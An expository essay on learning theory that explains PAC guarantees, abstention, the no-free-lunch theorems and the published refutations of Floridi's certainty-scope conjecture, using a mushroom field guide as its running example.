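# Learning-theory limits on AI systems that are both broad and reliable

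## What do "broad" and "reliable" mean for a learning system?

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a program can learn from examples, how many examples it needs, and what can be proved about the result. Much of the field goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Valiant counted a program as learned if a machine had acquired it without being explicitly programmed, and asked which kinds of program a machine could provably learn in a feasible number of steps. More recently, *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) cited the field's theorems in support of a philosophical conjecture that no AI system can combine wide scope with certainty that its outputs are correct. Whether the theorems support this conjecture depends on what "wide" and "certain" mean, and learning theory has several meanings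 for each.

### Twenty questions about a mushroom

A software field guide could ask a forager twenty yes/no questions about a mushroom, such as whether it has gills or whether its flesh turns blue when cut, and then reply "edible" or "not edible". Each answer is a feature, and a full set of twenty answers is an input, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs.

The *specification*, or *target*, is the rule that gives the correct label for each of those inputs. A *learner* is a procedure that takes training data, here a list of mushrooms with their twenty answers and their correct labels, and returns a *predictor*: the finished guide, which maps every input to a label. The *input distribution* D describes how often each input turns up, which will differ between a pine wood and a meadow. The *error* of a predictor h, when the target is f, is the probability that h mislabels a mushroom drawn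 from D:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe the same setup with papayas instead of mushrooms. They stress that the learner has no access to D or f except through the training data.

The crudest learner memorises its training data. It returns a predictor that repeats the stored label for any input in that data and outputs "not edible" for everything else. This predictor makes no mistakes on the training data but carries no information about any other input. To generalise beyond the training data, a learner has to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well, a preference called *inductive bias*. A common way to build it in is to restrict the learner, before any data arrive, to a set of candidate rules called a *hypothesis class*. One example is the class of rules of the form "edible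 exactly when these questions have these answers". For each of the 20 questions, such a rule requires a yes, requires a no, or ignores the question, so the class contains 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. This is tiny compared with the number of possible targets, which is 2^1,048,576 (a number with 315,653 digits) because a target can attach either label to each of 1,048,576 inputs.

Twenty answers about a mushroom may not be enough to determine whether it is edible. If three in ten mushrooms with a certain set of answers are poisonous, labelling them all edible is wrong three times in ten, and no learner can do better from those answers alone. This error arises because the features leave out relevant information. It would occur even in a guide to a single species, so it does not depend on breadth, and the definitions below exclude it by assuming one correct label per input.

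### Broad over what?

*Breadth over inputs*, the usual sense of "broad", means that the system accepts a great variety of inputs. Floridi's measure of scope is of this kind, since it depends only on the input and output spaces. This breadth alone is easy to achieve. If the specification is "edible exactly when the answer to question 7 is yes", a one-line predictor is right on all 1,048,576 inputs. If the form had forty more questions, the same line would be right on all 2^60 inputs, more than a billion billion.

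*Breadth over targets* means succeeding whichever rule turns out to be the correct one. Only a learner can have it. A finished predictor attaches one label to each input, so it agrees completely with exactly one target out of the 2^1,048,576. A chatbot that takes on many tasks may look like an exception, but its user describes the task in the prompt, which makes the task part of the input, and the breadth is again breadth over inputs. (If the prompt also contains worked examples, the chatbot is doing a learner's job as well, and both kinds of breadth are in play.)

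*Breadth over distributions* means keeping the error low wherever the inputs come from.

A system can have any of these without the others. Suppose that only 100 of the million-odd inputs ever occur in one particular wood. Once the training data contain all 100, the memorising learner has zero error in that wood for every possible target, so it has complete breadth over targets on that one distribution. In a meadow with different mushrooms, the guide outputs "not edible" for all of them. The question-7 predictor has zero error in every possible wood and meadow, but only for one target. A learner restricted to the 3.5 billion rules above falls between these two, since it can do well on every distribution as long as the true specification is one of those rules.

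### How strong a guarantee?

The weakest guarantee in common use is a low average error under one known or assumed distribution. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, recommends this kind of analysis for applications where the designers understand their inputs in detail, but warns that for some problems it encourages solutions overfitted to the assumed distribution. If the mushroom guide has an error of 1% when all inputs are equally likely, it is wrong on about 10,486 inputs, and in a place where only those inputs occur, it is always wrong. For many real systems, the distribution is not available. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution for something like autonomous driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation.

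A *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct") does not assume a known distribution. In the textbook form, a hypothesis class is PAC learnable if some learner, given at least m examples drawn independently from a distribution, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor whose error on that same distribution is at most ε. The same learner must do this for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution, and every target that some rule in the class matches without error. The number m may depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution or the target.

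Neither tolerance can be set to zero in general. The training data are random, so they might consist of one mushroom type over and over, and δ covers that chance. Even a representative sample is finite and will miss some rare inputs, and ε covers the resulting error. PAC is stronger than an average-case guarantee mostly because it must hold for every distribution. The "probably" adds little, because an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows that, for a given distribution, having small error with high probability once there are enough data is equivalent to having an expected error that shrinks to zero as the data grow.

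The definition is also permissive, because every finite hypothesis class is PAC learnable. The class of all 2^1,048,576 targets in the mushroom problem is finite, so the problem is PAC learnable with no inductive bias, but learning it that way would take an impractical number of examples.

Valiant's original definition asked for more than the textbook one in two respects. The learner had to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and of the precision asked for. And the predictor could err in one direction only: it must never output "yes" where "no" is correct, on any input, though it may miss a small fraction of the true yeses. The 3.5 billion mushroom rules show how a learner can manage this:

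1. Take the first edible mushroom in the training data and require all twenty of its answers.
2. For each further edible mushroom, drop every requirement that it violates.
3. Return the rule that remains.

If the true specification is in the class, every edible mushroom satisfies its requirements, so the procedure never drops any of those requirements. The remaining rule is therefore at least as strict as the true one, and every mushroom it labels edible is edible, without exception. It can err only by rejecting edible mushrooms, and with enough data the average rate of these errors becomes small.

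Correctness on *every input* is an even stronger requirement, because h(x) must equal f(x) for all 1,048,576 values of x. Floridi's certainty is this kind of worst-case guarantee. A single wrong label violates it, even though the error rate under a uniform distribution would be less than one in a million.

The strongest guarantee is correctness on every input, with a proof. Unlike the previous guarantee, it requires people to know that the predictor is correct. A predictor filled in by coin flips could happen to be right everywhere without anyone knowing. If the input space is small enough, the proof can consist of checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) includes a brute-force proof that runs a small model on all 64^4 valid inputs, about 16.8 million, or sixteen times the size of the mushroom space. The result is a bound on the model's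 performance, which need not be perfect. Other proofs in the paper split the inputs into parts and bound the performance on each part, and those bounds carry over to any distribution on the valid inputs.

Checking every input is impossible when inputs can be of any size. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small learned components that answer yes/no questions about people in a family from chains of statements. For each of the 23 training runs that learned the task, the researchers proved that the component never outputs "yes" when the answer is "no", and that it answers correctly at every size, within stated limits (no circular family relations, questions about two different people, a set number of processing loops). The proof-checking program Lean confirmed nine of these proofs. One of the failed runs got all 3,000 random test cases right, but in those tests the researchers let it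 run until it settled. At the loop count where its output matters, it went wrong starting at chains of four statements, and the proof check rejected it.

These proofs cover only what the component does with its input bits, so how accurately the language model supplies those bits still has to be measured. The proofs also require an exact specification. One exists for family relations, but nobody has a formula for whether a mushroom is edible, so a proof that the guide is right on every input would have to start from a complete table of correct labels.

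### Declining to answer

A system may also decline to answer some inputs, or *abstain*. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such a system as an ordinary predictor paired with a selection function that determines, for each input, whether the system outputs the predictor's label. The system's *coverage* is the probability, under the input distribution, that it answers. Its error is now measured only on the inputs it answers. Each guarantee has a version with abstention.

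| Guarantee | If the system always answers | If it may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Error at most ε under one stated distribution | Error among answered inputs at most ε, and coverage at least c, under that distribution |
| PAC | For every distribution and every target in the class, error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data | The same, with a bound on the error among answered inputs and a bound on coverage |
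| Every input | The right label for every input | No wrong label for any input it answers |
| Every input, proved | A proof of the above | A proof of the above |

El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system can trivially achieve zero error by rejecting every input. An error rate therefore means little here without the coverage, which is the fraction of inputs the system answers. Coverage is an average over a distribution of inputs, so it can change when the distribution does. For example, a system that identifies mushrooms could give answers for 99% of those in one wood and none in the next.

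Some systems that seem to lack abstention have it in another form. If the strict mushroom learner from above prints "don't know" wherever its rule outputs "not edible", the rule stays the same, but the guide now never gives a wrong answer, and its coverage is the share of mushrooms that it calls edible. People can also add abstention to a predictor after training. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) summarises one method, which rejects the inputs on which a trained neural network's confidence score is low and so keeps the error on the rest below a chosen level with high probability.

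### The order of "for every" and "there is"

Two sentences about the mushroom guide use almost the same words:

- For every target there is a learner that does well on it.
- There is a learner that does well on every target.

The statement "for every target, there is a learner that succeeds" is trivially true but useless, because for any target f, a learner that ignores its data and always returns f succeeds. The statement "there is a learner that succeeds on every target" is stronger, since it requires a single procedure chosen before anyone knows the target, and it is false in general.

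*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses an example of bowls of oatmeal with three yes/no features, which gives 8 possible inputs and 256 targets, or ways to label all the inputs. If a learner is given the correct labels of six inputs, four targets still fit, one for each way to label the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two inputs, it is right on both for one target, right on one for two targets, and wrong on both for the last. Some learner would be right on both inputs for any given one of these targets, but no learner is right on both for all four.

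More generally, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that every learner whose training set is smaller than half the input space (fewer than 524,288 examples, for the mushrooms) is likely to do badly on some distribution where another learner succeeds. Hirata (2026) has since produced a computer-checked proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*. The theorem needs a limit on the size of the training set because the memorising learner is good for every target when the data contain all 1,048,576 labels.

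Such statements can be read as a game whose moves happen in the order the statement lists them. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition, the designer first commits to a learning algorithm. An adversary who knows the algorithm then picks a distribution and a target from the hypothesis class. Finally, the algorithm receives training data and returns a predictor. The learner also moves first in a PAC guarantee, which makes the guarantee harder to achieve, but the learner can win with a modest number of examples because the adversary is limited to a hypothesis class.

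The predictor, however, comes last, because it is learned from data drawn from the distribution the adversary picked. The guarantee covers its error on that distribution alone, so "for every distribution" in the PAC definition is much weaker than correctness on every input. A fixed predictor with zero error under every distribution would have to be right on every input, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single mushroom.

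The troublesome order is not a problem for finished predictors. For any target, a table of its 1,048,576 correct labels is a predictor that is right on every input, and it fits in 128 kilobytes. The no-free-lunch theorem limits how reliably a learner can work out that table from only some of its entries.

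## What is the certainty–scope conjecture, and does it hold as stated?

Floridi contrasted two kinds of AI. Classical symbolic programs, which apply hand-written rules, can be proved to produce no errors, but they work only in narrow domains that someone has structured in advance. Generative models accept almost any text or image, but they make mistakes. Floridi conjectured that this contrast reflects a general law, wrote the law as an inequality, and invited others to prove or refute it. The inequality is false as written, because some very simple programs violate it.

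### The inequality and its correction

Suppose a system M accepts inputs from a set I and returns outputs from a set O. Write f_M(x) for its output on the input x, and Spec(x) for the correct output. Floridi defines two quantities:

- Certainty: C(M) = 1 − (the highest value of Pr[f_M(x) ≠ Spec(x)] over all x in I)
- Scope: S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

Certainty is therefore one minus the error probability on the input where the system does worst. K(I) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the input set, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of that set, and K(O) is the same for the output set. The conjecture is that there is a constant k, the same for all systems, such that

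C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" system M. A footnote puts k between 0 and 1. Two consequences follow directly: a system with C = 1 has a scope of at most k, and a system with a scope above k has C below 1.

Under this bound, a system with a scope of 1,000 bits must have a certainty below 0.001, which means it is wrong more than 99.9% of the time on at least one input.

The inequality above is the corrected one. *Philosophy & Technology* published the article in 2025 and a correction later that year, and Floridi thanks Alberto Messina for pointing out mistakes in the earlier formulation. *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025) quotes the earlier form as 1 − C(M) · S(M) ≥ k. Under the usual order of operations, this is the corrected inequality with 1 − k in place of k. If it instead means (1 − C) · S ≥ k, a system with perfect certainty would make the left side zero, so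 no such system could exist at any scope, and Floridi's own examples of certainty would be impossible.

Floridi guesses that the relation will prove to be an empirical regularity, which could have exceptions. But the conjecture is stated as an inequality covering every sufficiently expressive system, so a single exception would refute it. Whether a system can serve as a counterexample therefore depends on whether it is sufficiently expressive, a term Floridi does not define.

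### One wrong answer in a trillion

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so its error probability on any one input is either 0 or 1. C is then 1 if the system is right on every input, and 0 otherwise. A calculator that gets one sum in a trillion wrong has C = 0, the same as one that gets every sum wrong. Both satisfy the inequality whatever their scope, since zero times any scope is zero. For deterministic systems, the conjecture therefore implies only that a wide system errs at least once, not how often it errs.

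C can take values in between if the outputs are partly random, as when a chatbot samples its words, but the inequality then has a different problem. A system could ignore the yes/no questions it receives and answer each by flipping a fair coin. Whatever the specification, it would be right with probability 1/2 on every input, so C = 1/2. Its scope can be arbitrarily large, because there are infinitely many possible sets of questions but only finitely many programs below any given length, so some sets have a complexity above any chosen number. Once S exceeds 2k, the system violates the inequality, even though it is clearly unreliable. The fault is in the bound, which requires wide systems to do worse than chance on some input.

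Repeated runs can also raise C without changing S. Suppose a system answers yes/no questions and is right with probability at least 0.7 on every one. It now runs 101 times on the same question, with fresh randomness each time, and returns the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard probability bound, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in 3,000, so C is now above 0.999. The sets I and O stay the same, and so does S. The extra certainty requires more computing time, which the inequality doesn't include.

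C also doesn't account for proof. Floridi describes certainty as demonstrable, but a system can have C = 1 even if no one can prove that it does.

### Scope and the copying program

S is supposed to measure how wide a domain the system covers, but Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard the domain is to describe. A very large domain can have a very short description. For example, a program that lists all binary strings up to length n needs only a short loop and the number n. For n = 1,000,000, the number takes 20 bits, and the set has 2^1,000,001 − 1 members.

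The mushroom guide shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 1,048,576 possible inputs are all the strings of twenty yes/no answers, which a very short program can list. If a coin flip decided whether the guide accepts each input, the flips would almost certainly have no pattern, so the shortest description of the accepted set would be about as long as the list of flips, around a million bits. Removing about half the inputs would therefore make the guide's "scope" enormously larger.

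S also doesn't measure how hard it is to compute the right outputs from the inputs. Suppose I and O are both the set of all strings up to length n, and the specification is that the output equals the input. A one-line program that copies its input is provably right on every input, so C = 1. Its scope is 2K(I). For any k, some n makes K(I) larger than k, again because there are infinitely many n and only finitely many short programs. The copying program therefore refutes the inequality for every constant k, and its domain is also vast in the ordinary sense. A system that had to break a cipher, turning every scrambled string back into the original of the same length, could have the same I and O and therefore the same scope.

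Floridi's inequality could instead use the complexity of the mapping, not that of the two sets. This would deal with the copying program, whose mapping is very simple, but the inequality would still fail. If the correct labels for the mushroom inputs were random, a table of them would still be right on every input, and the mapping would almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) uses a similar measure for a different trade-off. Its main theorem relates the performance of a generative system, the complexity of the relation between inputs and outputs, and the length of explanations. The paper concludes that where this relation is complex, as it usually is for large-scale AI, one has to give up either good performance or completely faithful short explanations.

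Messina has proposed a version that uses Shannon information. Shannon's entropy measures how many bits it takes, on average, to report the outcome of a random process. Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* gives the example of two flips of an ordinary coin, which take two bits to report, whereas a message the receiver already knows takes none. The simplest Shannon version of scope would add the entropy of the inputs to the entropy of the outputs. This is closer to breadth, because a system that only receives one input would get an entropy of zero, however complicated that input was. It also makes scope depend on the input distribution, so the same mushroom guide could have a wide scope in a meadow and a narrow one in a wood.

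The copying program is still a counterexample, and a simpler one. If all strings of length n are equally likely, its inputs and outputs each have n bits of entropy, so C × S = 2n. Any version of the conjecture that multiplies certainty by some measure of the two domains has the same problem if that measure can grow without limit while the task stays easy.

### Immediato's disproof

*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) is the most detailed published refutation. Because Floridi does not specify which systems are sufficiently expressive, Immediato works with a simple class in which I and O are finite and non-empty and the system returns some output for every input. Floridi also does not say which of two standard kinds of Kolmogorov complexity he means, so Immediato gives a separate argument for each. *Plain* complexity allows any string of bits as a program, while *prefix* complexity requires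 that no program be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* uses the plain kind and notes that information theorists often prefer the prefix kind for its better properties.

The argument for prefix complexity takes four steps:

1. The empty program, with zero bits, is the beginning of every string. If it were valid, no other program could be, and the machine could produce only one output. Every valid program therefore has at least one bit.
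2. It follows that K(I) ≥ 1 and K(O) ≥ 1, so every system has S ≥ 2.
3. Take any system with C ≥ 1/2. The conjecture requires S ≤ k/C, which is at most 2k, and since k is below 1, this is less than 2.
4. S would have to be both at least 2 and less than 2, which is impossible.

The contradiction arises for every system that is right at least half the time on its worst input, including a controller that reads one switch and turns one lamp on or off. With k below 1, the inequality therefore excludes the narrow, certain systems it was meant to allow.

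This argument depends on the footnote because it works only if k < 1 in general, or k < 2 if the system is perfect. If Floridi replaced the footnote with "k is some constant, perhaps a large one", a floor of two bits would not contradict the conjecture. He would have good reason to do so, because a threshold below one bit is more precise than Kolmogorov complexity itself, which can shift by a constant that may well exceed one bit when the programming language changes.

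The argument for plain complexity constructs a counterexample:

1. Take any finite input set I.
2. Choose a number T. There are 2^(T+1) − 1 strings of at most T bits, so at most that many objects have a complexity of T or less. There are infinitely many finite sets, so some output set O has K(O) > T.
3. Choose any specification that assigns a member of O to each member of I, and let the system be that specification: f_M(x) = Spec(x) for every x. A finite table is enough to implement it.
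4. The system makes no errors, so C = 1, and S is greater than T. If T is at least k, then C × S > k.

Immediato states this result for k between 0 and 1, but no step uses that restriction, so the construction also works for larger k. It works for prefix complexity too, because the count in step 2 still holds. This second argument therefore refutes the inequality under either definition and for any constant.

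The constructed system need not be broad in any ordinary sense. If the input set I contains a single input and the output set O contains a single random string of a million bits, the system always prints that string, yet its scope S is about a million. For someone who cares about breadth over inputs, the copying program is the better counterexample.

Immediato also extends the result to any accuracy measure that gives a score of 1 to a system that matches the specification on every input. Such measures include average accuracy under an input distribution and accuracy within a tolerance. The inequality therefore still fails when C is defined by one of these less strict measures instead of by worst-case accuracy.

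### What a stipulated system leaves open

In step 3, Immediato sets the system equal to its specification, so nobody has to discover the specification, learn it from examples, or check that it captures what users want. This is legitimate against a claim about all systems, because one exception refutes a universal claim, wherever the exception came from. But it leaves open whether anyone could obtain such a system for a task whose correct answers are not already written down. The copying program has a milder form of the same limitation, because its specification is so simple that a programmer can implement it directly.

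Floridi could reply that tables and copying programs are not "sufficiently expressive". Immediato anticipates this reply and points out that the examples motivating the conjecture include symbolic devices with finite domains and models with large but finite vocabularies, which a definition excluding all finite systems would also exclude. This is a good objection to that definition, but it does not rule out a narrower definition, such as one that covers only systems trained on a limited sample of a task that nobody can specify in full. The narrower definition would have to identify its systems without referring to their errors, because otherwise the conjecture would be true by definition. It would also make the conjecture a claim about learners, like the no-free-lunch theorems and PAC bounds, whereas C and S are properties of a finished system.

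### Could anyone apply the inequality?

Before he disproved the conjecture, Immediato argued that it was unusable. He pointed out that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary objects, so engineers and regulators cannot calculate S for a real system. People sometimes approximate it by the size of a compressed file, but he considers such estimates too dependent on context for safety-critical work. He also objected that Floridi treats certainty and scope as fixed properties of a machine, when in practice they change over time and depend on human oversight and the setting.

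The same paper also claimed that nobody could prove or disprove the formulation. His own later disproof shows that this was too strong. Showing that sets of high complexity exist is enough to refute the inequality, and we can show this by counting programs, without computing the complexity of any particular set.

Applying the inequality to a given system is much harder, because it requires a *lower* bound on the complexity of that system's domains. Upper bounds are easy to get, since any program that outputs the set provides one. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which states that no formal system can prove that a particular object has a complexity of at least c once c is large enough. If a system could prove this for a complexity of a billion bits, a program could search through all the system's proofs until it found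 such a proof, and then print the object. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the object's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits and the proof would be wrong.

Knowing how an object was produced sometimes overcomes this obstacle. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proves lower bounds for *typical* inputs to an iterative system by showing that the fixed rule the system applies repeatedly can account for only a constant part of the complexity. Bounds for typical inputs are of limited use to a regulator assessing one particular product.

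The difficulty of measuring scope (S) matters most for Floridi's guess that the trade-off is an empirical regularity. Testing this would require plotting certainty against scope for many real systems. But nobody can compute scope exactly, and every deterministic system with a known error has a certainty of zero. An empirical version would need different measures of both, such as an error rate on a stated distribution and a count of the tasks the system handles.

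### Claims that need theorems of their own

Breadth and reliability may still be hard to combine, even though the inequality fails. The counterexamples do not refute several related claims, because those claims concern something that C and S do not measure. Each claim needs its own definitions and proof.

One such claim is that no learner can acquire a broad and error-free system from limited data. The table of random mushroom labels is not a counterexample, because nobody learned it from a sample. A precise version of the claim has to state which targets the learner might face, how many examples it receives, and whether it must succeed on every input or only on most.

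Even if a broad system is always right, nobody may be able to prove it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) treats compliance with a policy as a property of encoded records of a system's behaviour, and shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant record once the records are complex enough. This limits a single verifier that has to handle all cases. It does not imply that the system ever violates the policy, and it does not rule out proving a particular case correct with a certificate made for that case, which is the approach the paper recommends. The copying program is consistent with the theorem because a single short proof covers all of its inputs.

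A third claim is that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove this in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it always matches or exceeds human capability.

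Their proofs draw on Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In a rough version of such an argument, a program P asks the AI system whether P will stop. P runs forever if the system answers "yes" and stops otherwise. Either "yes" or "no" would be false, so an accurate system has to abstain, and P stops. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that P stops, but if the system gave that answer, P would run forever.

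This theorem is much closer to what Floridi had in mind than his own inequality is, because it proves that a form of certainty is incompatible with a form of breadth. The system in the theorem never gives a wrong answer but fails to answer some problems that a person can solve, so the result does not show that broad systems must err. Nor does it establish that such problems are common among the questions people ask.

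## What do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out?

People who doubt that a learner can acquire a broad, error-free system from limited data often cite "the no-free-lunch theorem", but two different results go by that name. The older one, an averaging theorem that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, is that every learner has the same average error over all possible targets. The other, a worst-case theorem from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is that every learner does badly on some target. Both are correct, but what the averaging theorem implies about real learning depends on an assumption that the worst-case theorem doesn't need.

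### The averaging theorem

In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's oatmeal example, a learner is given the labels, tasty or not, of six out of eight bowls. Four possible targets remain, one for each way of labelling the other two bowls. Whatever the learner predicts for those two bowls, its error on them averages 1/2 over the four targets.

This doesn't depend on what the six labels were. The 256 targets fall into 64 groups of four, one group for each way to label the six seen bowls. The average error within each group is 1/2, so the average over all 256 targets is also 1/2. A learner that flips coins has this average, and so does one that looks for a pattern in the data and predicts the opposite.

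Wolpert and Schaffer's general version covers any finite number of inputs, any input distribution and partly random labels. It counts only errors on inputs outside the training data, which Wolpert considers the better measure of generalisation. Most of learning theory counts errors on all inputs, but the two measures differ little on a large domain. If all inputs are equally likely, the expected gap is at most the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples in the mushroom problem, which has 1,048,576 inputs, that is less than 0.001.

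Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". His best-known illustration compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, the user holds back part of the data, trains each learner on the rest, and keeps the one whose predictor makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation does the same but keeps the one with the *most* errors. Both have the same average error over all targets, and Wolpert inferred that neither is better justified.

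### The worst-case theorem

Suppose a learner predicts yes/no labels and receives m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a distribution over inputs and a noise-free target for which the learner has at least a 1/7 probability, over the training data, of returning a predictor with an error of at least 1/8. A learner that always returns that target has no error there.

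Here is the proof for a mushroom guide with m = 1,000:

1. Pick any 2m inputs, here 2,000 kinds of mushroom. Let the distribution draw each of these equally often and all other kinds never.
2. Choose the target at random, by flipping a fair coin for the label of each kind.
3. The 1,000 training examples include at most 1,000 kinds, so at least half of the 2,000 kinds remain unseen.
4. The coin flip for an unseen kind has no effect on the training data. The learner's prediction for that kind is therefore independent of the correct label and is wrong with probability 1/2.
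5. The expected error, over both the random target and the random training data, is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
6. If the average over targets is at least 1/4, at least one target has an expected error of 1/4 or more. Fix that target.
7. Let p be the probability, over the training data, that the error reaches 1/8. Since no error exceeds 1, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This can only be 1/4 or more if p is at least 1/7.

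(The textbook pairs up targets that differ on a single unseen input instead of flipping coins, but the argument is the same.)

Step 2 averages over targets, as Wolpert does, but only to show that a bad target exists. The proof doesn't use the average after step 6, and it doesn't assume that real targets resemble coin flips.

The bad distribution depends on the size of the training set. With 10,000 examples from the same 2,000 kinds, fewer than 1% of the kinds would remain unseen on average, and even the memorising learner would have a low error for every target. To defeat a learner with 10,000 examples, the adversary must spread the distribution over 20,000 kinds. So the theorem rules out any learner that, with one fixed sample size below half the domain, is good enough for every target and every distribution. It does not describe a fixed problem that stays unlearnable however many examples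 the learner gets.

### Are all learners equivalent?

Averaging over all targets with equal weight is equivalent to labeling each input by a fair coin flip, as in step 2 of the proof. The labels of seen inputs then carry no information about the labels of unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier work by Rao and colleagues, object that Wolpert's average therefore assumes that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well.

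If coin flips set all the labels and every input is equally likely, the probability that at least one of the 3.5 billion mushroom rules from earlier has an error below 49.5% or above 50.5% is less than one in a trillion. A learner that picks the rule with the best fit to its data does no better than one that picks the worst fit, because the class contains no good or bad rules. Learning theory proves that the best-fit learner gets close to the best rule in its class and the worst-fit learner gets close to the worst. This is compatible with the averaging theorem because the best and worst rules have almost the same error on Wolpert's average.

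The theorem also holds for some unequal weightings of the targets. Suppose that only targets with an even number of tasty bowls ever occur, which rules out half of the 256 targets. After six bowls, two targets still fit, and they disagree about both of the remaining bowls. A learner that guesses one of these targets has an error of 0 or 1, and any other guess has an error of 1/2 either way, so every learner still averages 1/2. Rao and colleagues found a wider class of uneven distributions with the same result. But as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, these distributions all keep a certain symmetry. In the oatmeal example, each unseen bowl has to remain equally likely to be tasty or not, given the labels already seen. If similar bowls tend to taste similar, this condition fails and some learners are better than others.

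Wolpert replied to this objection that, of all the ways of weighting the targets, as many favour learner A over learner B as the reverse. He argued that anyone who thinks the real world favours A must justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the assumption of evenness from the targets to the weightings. They also doubt that a probability distribution over every possible learning problem describes anything real, and they put the burden of proof on Wolpert. I think they are right about the equivalence claim. But Wolpert's earlier, more modest point still stands. Pure reasoning cannot rule out a patternless world, so nobody can use it alone to work out how to generalise.

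Other results reach the sceptical part of Wolpert's conclusion without averaging. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave one in 1963 for programs that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such program, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the program gave a probability of at most 1/2. The program never settles on the right predictions for this sequence. But the sequence is computable, since we can work out each bit by running the program, so some other program predicts it perfectly.

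Gordon Belot, also a philosopher, has proved stronger theorems of this kind for several definitions of success. Every computable learner has an "evil twin", which succeeds only on sequences where the first learner fails. Every computable learner can also be improved on, since another learner succeeds on all the same sequences and more. This second result means that learners are not all equivalent, because some are strictly better than others, even though none is best.

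Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own defence of learning algorithms starts from the fact that many take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user supplies. For example, *empirical risk minimisation* returns the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to this procedure once the class is fixed, but it can still be good relative to whatever class it receives. With 10,000 examples and the 3.5 billion mushroom rules, its expected error is within 3.4 percentage points of the best rule's error, for every distribution. The opposite procedure, which maximises errors on the training data, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst rule's. A mycologist who has reason to believe that the class contains a good rule therefore has reason to trust empirical risk minimisation, but not its opposite.

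This justification depends on the mycologist's belief about the class. That belief rests on earlier observations and further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying these leads back to David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction, the question of what entitles anyone to infer the unobserved from the observed. They also accept that deep learning fits their account poorly. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so the hypothesis class contributes very little bias. Most of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to produce functions that are simple in some sense. Nobody can yet write down the assumption on which the justification depends for the systems that prompted Floridi's conjecture.

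### Where could a good bias come from?

People keep the biases that worked on earlier problems, but past problems are informative only to a learner that already has some bias about how problems relate to each other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by applying the no-free-lunch argument to the series of problems. Suppose a learner has seen the complete correct table for each of 100 past problems. If we number all the possible tables, we can treat the map from problem number to table number as a single unknown function, and the learner has seen 100 of its values. By the same counting as before, each possible table for problem 101 appears in equally many continuations of the series.

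Their running example uses a function from the numbers 0–18 to the numbers 0–18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits the data and gives f(0) = 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

A preference for small hypothesis classes does not favor either formula, because each belongs to a class of 361 functions. The first belongs to the class of straight lines. The second, multiplied out, begins x³ − 4x², and its class contains every cubic that begins this way. That class looks tailored to the data, but its size gives no reason to reject it. For yes/no labels, one can take any hypothesis class, choose a set of inputs, and flip the labels that every rule gives to those inputs. The resulting class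 has the same VC dimension, the measure of flexibility on which many guarantees depend. If someone did this to the 3.5 billion mushroom rules with a random half of the inputs, the scrambled class would have the same guarantee against overfitting, but no sensible person would expect it to contain a good rule for real mushrooms.

The same problem applies to evolution, because selection helps only if the initial population already favours some functions. In the paper's thought experiment, each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on these 19 numbers and survives a day only if its output equals that day's input. If the first generation contains every function equally often, the creatures that survive the inputs 4, 8 and 11 do no better than chance on a new input, so only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day.

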